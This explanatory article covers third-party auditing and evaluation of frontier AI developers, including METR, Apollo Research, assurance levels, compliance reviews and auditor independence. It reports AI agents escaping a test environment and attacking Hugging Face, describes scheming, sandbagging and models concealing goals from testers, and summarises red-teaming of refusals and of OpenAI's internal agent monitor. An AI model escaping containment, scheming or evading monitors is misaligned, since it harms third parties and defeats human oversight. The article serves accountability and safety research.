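# Third-party auditing of frontier AI: METR, other evaluators and the law

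## What a third-party audit is and who carries out AI evaluations

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, a body independent of the company examines its claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Such audits matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Accountants have long examined company accounts in this way, and testing laboratories do something similar for electrical goods. Auditing is very new for frontier AI, and it is doubtful whether anyone has yet carried out a full audit.

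Audits are needed because developers hold evidence that outsiders can't see. A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous abilities its staff found in testing, how well the safeguards held up and which systems it runs only inside the company. Users, insurers, investors and legislators see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Publishing more would help only up to a point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders often need expert help to interpret the material, and that published results seldom include enough detail to show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They also see a conflict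 of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing its competitors, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a launch early. An audit gets around these problems by letting an outside auditor examine the confidential evidence and give the public a conclusion.

### One claim, five kinds of check

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Evaluators, red-teamers, compliance reviewers, certifiers and auditors could all examine that claim, but they would report quite different things.

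An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask the model questions about laboratory protocols and compare its answers with those of trained biologists, or give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and see which gets further. The result's value depends on whether the test captures what stops a novice in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns in its report on third-party assessments that a test of pathogen knowledge may reflect little more than general microbiology. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation gives only a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do, so even a very low score can't prove that the system is incapable of worse.

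Red-teaming means testing a model by attacking it as a malicious user would. Red-teamers disguise requests, look for phrasings that get past the model's refusals, or split a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. This resembles penetration testing in computer security, where hired testers break into a client's systems by chaining small weaknesses together. A single successful attack refutes the developer's claim that its safeguards hold, but failure is harder to interpret because it may reflect the attackers' limited skill or time as much as the strength of the safeguards.

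A compliance reviewer checks whether the developer did what a law or its own safety framework required. (A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.) For example, the reviewer checks whether staff ran the promised biological tests before release and on the right version of the model, and whether the responsible executive approved the result. The reviewer can do this without examining much of the biology. If the company promised only weak tests, it can pass the review even if the model gives novices real help.

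Certification means formally attesting that a product meets a published standard, usually with a mark or certificate that the maker can display. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies consumer goods, and Brundage and colleagues say its mark goes on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, accredited outside firms known as notified bodies review the design of high-risk products and test them. A certifier would have trouble finding a standard to apply to the pathogen claim. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking, and without one there is no agreed line between harmless and unacceptable help. A certificate would also soon be out of date, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them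 no longer hold.

The auditor starts from the developer's claim and checks the evidence for it. This means finding out which version of the model the company tested and whether customers now use that version, what "novice" meant in the trials, and whether anyone left out an unfavourable result. The auditor reads internal reports, interviews the staff who ran the tests, and may repeat some of the tests or bring in evaluators and red-teamers to run new ones. The auditor also judges the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common faults in safety arguments includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and overconfidence about what an adversary cannot do. Finally, the auditor reports whether the evidence supports the claim, by which criteria and with how much confidence. In this case, the auditor would likely find that "cannot" is too strong and that the evidence supports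 only a weaker claim, for instance that the model added little to what the novices found online.

These activities overlap. An independent body that reviews compliance and reports a conclusion has carried out an audit with narrow criteria, and an auditor may also issue a certificate. Audits are easier to distinguish from evaluations, which can end with a number, because an auditor must also say what the number means for a claim the company has made or a rule it has to follow.

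### The definition of frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors from evaluation organisations, universities and policy institutes published the most developed definition of frontier AI auditing. In their definition, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

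If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass easily by claiming very little, for example that it had thought about safety before launch. The definition therefore includes standards, which may come from law, the company's own policies or good practice in the industry. The access requirement excludes studies that rely on the public version of a product, which is how most outsiders work. The word "practices" brings in the organisation behind the model, including its information security, its decisions about safety and the systems that only its own staff use. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and the authors concentrate on models whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, remain in the company's hands.

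Their vocabulary differs a little from common usage. "Assessment" is their umbrella term. "Verification" means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of models, systems or the organisations that run them, whereas most people in the field use it to mean a test of a model.

The authors wrote that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, "does not yet exist". They found that outside assessors mostly measured what models could do and seldom verified anything, partly because the companies' claims were too vague. For example, an auditor can only guess at what would make the pathogen claim false until the developer says what counts as help and who counts as a novice.

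### The parties to a check

Auditors in established fields classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, as when Anthropic's staff test its own model, Claude. In a second-party check, the examiner has a direct stake in the organisation, usually as a customer, such as a bank that tests a model before buying a licence. In a third-party check, the examiner has no such stake. Some real cases are harder to classify, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems, because a rival is not a customer but still has an interest in the outcome.

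Hiring an outsider is also not enough to make a check independent. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for cases where a developer brings in specialists to design a test in a field it knows poorly, or to add capacity during a busy period. It distinguishes this from work in which outsiders confirm the developer's results or test the model with their own methods. For example, biologists who write the questions for a developer's pathogen test are doing part of the developer's job, so someone else would have to audit their work.

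An audit involves the auditor, the auditee (the company under examination) and the people who rely on the report. For frontier AI, those people include customers, insurers, investors and governments. They cannot see the evidence and usually have no contract with the auditor, while the auditee controls the auditor's access and often pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to owe duties to the users of AI and the wider public, as well as to the client.

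### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals presented it as a pilot for the kind of evaluation that safe development would require. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and it became a separate nonprofit under its present name on 4 December 2023, according to METR's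 list of updates.

By then the team had worked with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and many people took this for auditing. METR responded on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that it should not be considered to have audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Its reasons are a fair guide to what an audit needs. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card, the document that describes the model's properties and risks, that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular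 task) and never had the final version, which had a longer context length and was better at solving problems. OpenAI added that ARC would need both before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

In the same statement, METR said its first priority was the science of evaluation and that it wanted to build test protocols for any auditor to use, including governments, companies' own teams and other outside bodies. It left open whether it would take on more third-party work itself, which depended partly on whether governments required access and whether companies would grant it.

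METR has since moved closer to auditing, though it does not call itself an auditor. In September 2026 it released a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's launch. In October it reported on a red-teaming exercise in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why, so a reviewer is judging the company's claims and not just measuring a model.

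The earliest of those reviews covered a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three METR employees are among the paper's authors, although the paper states that its authors do not all endorse every claim. METR calls the documents external reviews. Journalists use the word "audit" more freely. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes METR as auditing Anthropic's models and safety practices.

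### Other evaluators

Apollo Research mainly studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals that nobody intended, and this is the subject of its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, is one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI signed in November (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic, according to Infobae, and is the sort of organisation a developer would approach about the pathogen claim. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

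Brundage and colleagues would give most auditing to private bodies under public supervision, even though they report that the two government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology, and that a state that already regulates AI and directs national security policy would hold too much power over the industry if it also did the auditing. Their proposal depends on capable private auditors, of whom there are few.

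### Why demand rose in 2026

Demand for outside checks rose in 2026 largely because of events inside the companies. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September the heads of frontier companies called for a slower pace and pledged to let evaluators work inside their firms, and under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic gave a further reason for outside checks in October, saying that more powerful models had required stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments, and that it wanted to be publicly accountable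 for its decisions. The supply of evaluators has not kept pace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it had difficulty hiring. Business Standard reports that Barnes, speaking when METR had around 35 employees, said the shortage was of talent, not money.

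## Setting the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the developer have to settle what the auditor will examine, which rules to judge it by and how much confidence the conclusion should provide. A company can make an audit easier for itself at this stage without hiding anything. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to an assessment by METR and acknowledged in a footnote that it would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed a month earlier, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

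### What to audit

An audit of a single model takes the least work. An auditor can test the model in a few weeks without seeing much of the company, and can run the same tests on rival models for comparison. But customers use the model as part of a system, with filters that screen requests and answers, hidden instructions that steer the model, and staff who watch for abuse. A model that would explain how to grow a pathogen may do little harm behind good filters. A model that refuses such requests in a chat window may still cause harm as part of an agent that chains many actions together.

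An audit of the deployed system, including its safeguards, comes closer to the risk the public faces, but its findings soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change the risk by giving the model a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's overall risk from one part of it. A good result for the main product may mislead people about the rest of the company, which typically also runs research models, customised versions for particular clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company may also protect its public interface well but its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two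 frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

An auditor can instead check whether the company follows its own safety framework. This means examining people and decisions as well as software, which auditors in other industries have long done. But the auditor will miss any danger that the framework leaves out.

Brundage and colleagues would rather audit the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. Their auditor would study the company's models, computing hardware and governance together, because each helps to explain the others. For instance, computing power that the company can't account for may have gone into an undisclosed training run, and interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, supports their view. However, these broader audits take more time, money and specialists. Industry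 guidance has mostly covered narrower work, and the Frontier Model Forum expressly left broader auditing and regulatory compliance out of its report on third-party assessments. Apollo Research proposes auditing the training run as well, because a scheming model may conceal its goals or abilities from testers.

The parties also have to decide which risks to cover. Brundage and colleagues list deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found that it covered everything except cases that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. They read the California and New York frontier AI laws as entirely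 omitting harms from people's relationships with AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper noting that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports.

### Criteria from law, standards and the company itself

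Criteria can come from law, a technical standard or the company's own framework. The advantage of law is that the company can't rewrite it and its competitors face the same rules. A legislature can put audit criteria into a statute, as Illinois has done, or the government can set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to check whether companies meet them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects to licensing because he expects auditors who compete for clients to put speed and cost ahead of safety.

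Technical standards are usually more specific than statutes, but they cover only part of the field. Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard, but there is still no equivalent standard for dangerous capabilities.

People who rely on an audit need to see its criteria, wherever those criteria come from. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that both the criteria and the names of the companies covered would be secret. If the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell what a pass means. Some secrecy about test questions is still reasonable, because it keeps companies from training for the test and keeps dangerous details from attackers.

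For now the company's own framework is often the most detailed standard available. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. An auditor can use the framework to catch broken promises, but the company wrote it and can change it. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that the third version of the company's framework abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also complains about a second, weaker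 framework with no binding rules on internal deployment.

A company could therefore pass an audit every year while its standards fell. An auditor can make such a decline easier to notice by naming the version of the framework and listing what has changed since the last audit. Adding law and good industry practice to the criteria, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would also help. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, experts say that without agreed standards, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own criteria and conclusions.

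### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues describe in detail how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. They call this a compliance review and avoid the word "audit", which usually implies a legal duty, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. A separate adequacy review would cover whether the framework's promises are enough to control the risk. At the time of writing, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

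The authors offer three versions of the design, from cheap to thorough.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, system logs and technical tests |
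| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; give key stakeholders a summary | Publish the summary; give key stakeholders the details |
| Response to failures | Carry on | Delay certain steps until a few key areas comply | Delay certain steps until a broader set of key areas complies |
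| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. Homewood and colleagues start from an objective, such as keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They then list controls that would achieve the objective: two staff members are responsible for monitoring the safety case, on-call engineers have a procedure for escalating incidents, and the team reviews the threats every quarter and meets after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of these controls and notes any that staff don't carry out.

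The paper suggests that leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a first review. The minimalist one would be worth little to outsiders because, as the paper acknowledges, high-level documents give only limited assurance about what staff actually do. A company could also fail such a review, carry on as before and tell the public only that it had taken place.

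Even a thorough review can go wrong. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or legal trouble, so Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. If staff know the date of an annual review, they may behave better in the weeks around it. Reviews triggered by a model release partly avoid this problem because they take place when the risk is highest, but they can delay the release, and companies are likely to resist them. Reviewers can also be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach banking data at Capital One.

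### Turning a vague commitment into testable assertions

Reviewers also struggle with vaguely worded company commitments. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment the company could hardly break. They recommend if-then commitments, which state what action a given event will trigger.

Suppose a developer promises that "we will apply strong safeguards before deployment", and an auditor wants to test that promise for requests about pathogens. The promise doesn't specify how to measure "strong", and "deployment" may or may not include use by the company's own staff. The table breaks the promise into five assertions, with illustrative numbers.

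| Assertion | Evidence | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| The company has listed every place where the model will run, including internal tools, with the safeguards for each. | The dated list, compared with access logs and records of computing use | The model runs in an internal tool that is missing from the list. |
| Before testing, the company defined "strong": expert red-teamers get useful help on no more than 1 in 100 dangerous requests. | The test plan and its revision history | Staff set or loosened the limit after seeing results. |
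| The version due for release meets the limit. | Complete red-team logs and the auditor's repeat of a sample | More attacks succeed than the limit allows, or staff left failures out of the report. |
| Users get the same model and safeguards that the company tested. | Live system settings and test requests from ordinary accounts | One route to the model bypasses a filter. |
| A named executive approved the release after reading the results and before the first user had access. | The signed approval, the report attached to it and access logs | Access came first, or the executive saw a report without the bad results. |

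If the company won't define "strong", the auditor shouldn't choose a convenient meaning and pass the company on that basis. Homewood and colleagues note that a reviewer can report that it cannot determine compliance, and they suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording. That would at least give the company a reason to write clearer commitments.

A company that passes all five tests may still be unsafe, because its limit may be too lenient. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A reviewer assessing compliance would accept the limit because the company set it, but a reviewer assessing adequacy would probably object.

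### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor can check the same assertions lightly, for instance by reading access logs the company provides, or thoroughly, by extracting the logs directly from its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor took on trust. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

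At AAL-1, limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. They query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some internal information and written statements from managers, and the auditor interviews key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor takes the company's word for most other things and won't detect deliberate concealment. The paper estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and concedes that some professions would not count such work as an audit.

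An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and complete safety cases. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The auditor bases its conclusion mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. The audit can expose negligence, selective reporting and rules that staff ignore, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

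At AAL-3, high assurance, a lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialist subcontractors. They have full access to model weights and training data, may examine any process or decision, and monitor the company continuously. They also account for its computing power, so that they would detect a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the auditee must fund the audit. An audit at this level would uncover most concealment. The authors accept, though, that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high, because a sophisticated company might tamper with the monitoring.

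AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where the company may be cheating and has ample resources to do it. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, rely on logs that reveal tampering and even take sample chips apart. The paper draws on arms control here, and one use it suggests is verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. It estimates that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year.

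The January 2026 paper placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and said AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, agreed in November, appears to fall between the first two levels. According to Mowshowitz, a team of six will spend four months there with access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems, which is close to AAL-2. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds. Other engagements will probably be just as hard to grade, because each level combines time, access and independence, and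 a company may grant a lot of one and little of another.

### Cotra's objection

An audit needs claims that someone can check and methods for checking them. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that both are missing for the risk of people losing control of powerful AI systems. Companies describe their safety work too loosely for anyone to confirm or refute it, she says, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even for the next few months, because AI systems that help to build their successors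 might suddenly become far more capable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority, which fits her view that the science is unsettled.

Cotra is open to verification, but she thinks the field needs much more evidence first. She wants third parties to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, testing them in many ways and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then learn from each other's safety work, which they find legally and socially hard to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could help write the standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators had done a good job, which is difficult when evaluators publish only a verdict.

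Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. That investigation also shows how hard her alternative is. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Publishing the evidence lets readers catch errors of interpretation, but it doesn't help with evidence that a small team never had time to collect.

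Those who want audits now can reply that much of an audit does not require a theory of how a model might escape human control. An auditor can find out whether thieves could copy the model weights, whether staff ran the promised tests or whether an executive approved a release too early.

They can also argue that audits push companies to make clearer claims. For the Apollo assessment, OpenAI broke the question of whether its models could covertly work against their developers into four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: training did not incentivise subversion, strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are a real improvement on the loose statements Cotra complains about, though "strong" is no better defined here than in the earlier example. The claim about internal use is the easiest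 to refute, since one clear attempt in the logs would disprove it, but it is much harder to confirm, because a search that finds nothing may have missed an attempt.

Another reply is that Cotra's investigators would need much the same access as auditors, so a law or contract that secured it for one group could help the other. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

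Skilled evaluators can't apply a method that nobody has developed. This makes a Fortune (2026) commentary less convincing when it argues that the expertise for independent verification largely exists but lacks a system that requires and rewards it. Cotra's objection seems strongest against an auditor who declares a company's overall loss-of-control risk acceptable, and much weaker against one who reports narrower findings, publishes the evidence and gives no overall verdict.

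## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

Frontier developers usually choose their own outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts doubt the independence of evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI for this reason. A developer that wants a lenient audit can pick a firm that hopes to sell it other services, or one whose staff would like to work for it, and it can decline to invite back a firm that wrote a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that such incentives can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management.

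### Payment by the company under audit

When a client chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor risks losing the next contract if it reports bad news. The effect of this pressure is rarely visible in a single report but shows up across many, when results cluster just on the passing side of a limit or clients leave an auditor soon after a poor result.

Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis is the usual warning about letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Banks bundled loans together and paid rating agencies to grade the bundles. As Scholl describes it, if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies did not change this incentive. An agency that refused the business would have lost its market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings took about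 a decade to arrive and never threatened the firms' survival. AI auditors could face the same problem, because they would collect their fees soon, while any harm from an unsafe model might come much later and fall on other people.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that the industry adopt standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. One useful term would require the company to name every auditor it had approached or dismissed. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

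### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

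The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings at the same plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

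Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 percent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, nobody can separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

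The lesson about incentives should also apply to AI, because it isn't specific to auditing chimneys. A body other than the developer could choose the auditor, pay it a fixed fee and decide whether to hire it again.

The back-checks are much harder to copy. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later at little cost, and the law defines which readings are violations. To back-check an AI audit, a second team would need rare skills, secure access to the developer's systems and the same version of the model. Even then, two careful teams could disagree about whether a model would work against its developer, and the disagreement would not prove that either had been lenient. There are also too few AI auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Finally, the plants had reason to fear a regulator with legal powers, so honest AI audits alone might not change developers'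 behaviour as much.

Still, some parts of an AI audit are almost as easy to re-measure as smoke. A second team could check the access logs and the date an executive approved a release, or repeat a sample of the red-team attacks on a stored copy of the model. These checks would catch invented or careless work, but not an overly generous interpretation of the results.

### Other business and equity

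Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable customer. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Andersen's other clients then left, but Scholl doubts that the threat of losing clients disciplines auditors today, because governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

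An auditor may not be independent if it earns more from advising a company than from auditing it, or if it has to judge safeguards it helped to design. The simplest protection is to ban auditors from doing other significant business with the companies they audit. Anthropic's work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting group Accenture, is to cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture sells many services to a wide range of companies, so outsiders would need to know what other business it does with Anthropic before they could call Faculty independent.

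An auditor that owns shares in the company it audits profits when a good report raises the share price. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Former employees of AI companies are a particular problem because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, they often can't sell their shares until some time after they leave.

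A developer can also own shares in an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses this case to criticise AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't bar a competitor from doing so, though it does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, the danger would be that Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write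 medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

### Job moves and personal ties

AI companies pay very well and hire the same specialists as evaluation organizations, so an evaluator may be judging a future employer. Evaluators may also be judging former colleagues or their own past work. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. According to Bak-Coleman, an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so readers could discount the assessment, but the evaluator still worked on it. In another of his examples, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's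 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

Scientific journals have long dealt with conflicts of interest by asking about recent ties. The American journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing.

A long cooling-off period would make hiring harder in a field this small. METR already has trouble hiring, and the people who best understand how a frontier company trains its models have usually worked at one. An auditor may only need to keep recent employees away from assessments of their old company, and to remove anyone who starts job talks with the company under assessment. These rules would still leave some conflicts of interest, because a former OpenAI employee may hold OpenAI shares while assessing Anthropic.

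Social ties between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated someone who works there, would probably have to step aside. METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a more general test, in which staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff decide what the outsider would think.

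### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to grant it access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

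This pressure is the hardest to detect, because evaluators mostly respond to it by leaving things out. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic may only want to see whether SecureBio handles secrets carefully, but if SecureBio hopes for those expanded terms, it has a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

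A company can put pressure on its own staff as well. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, auditors will get less reliable information from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

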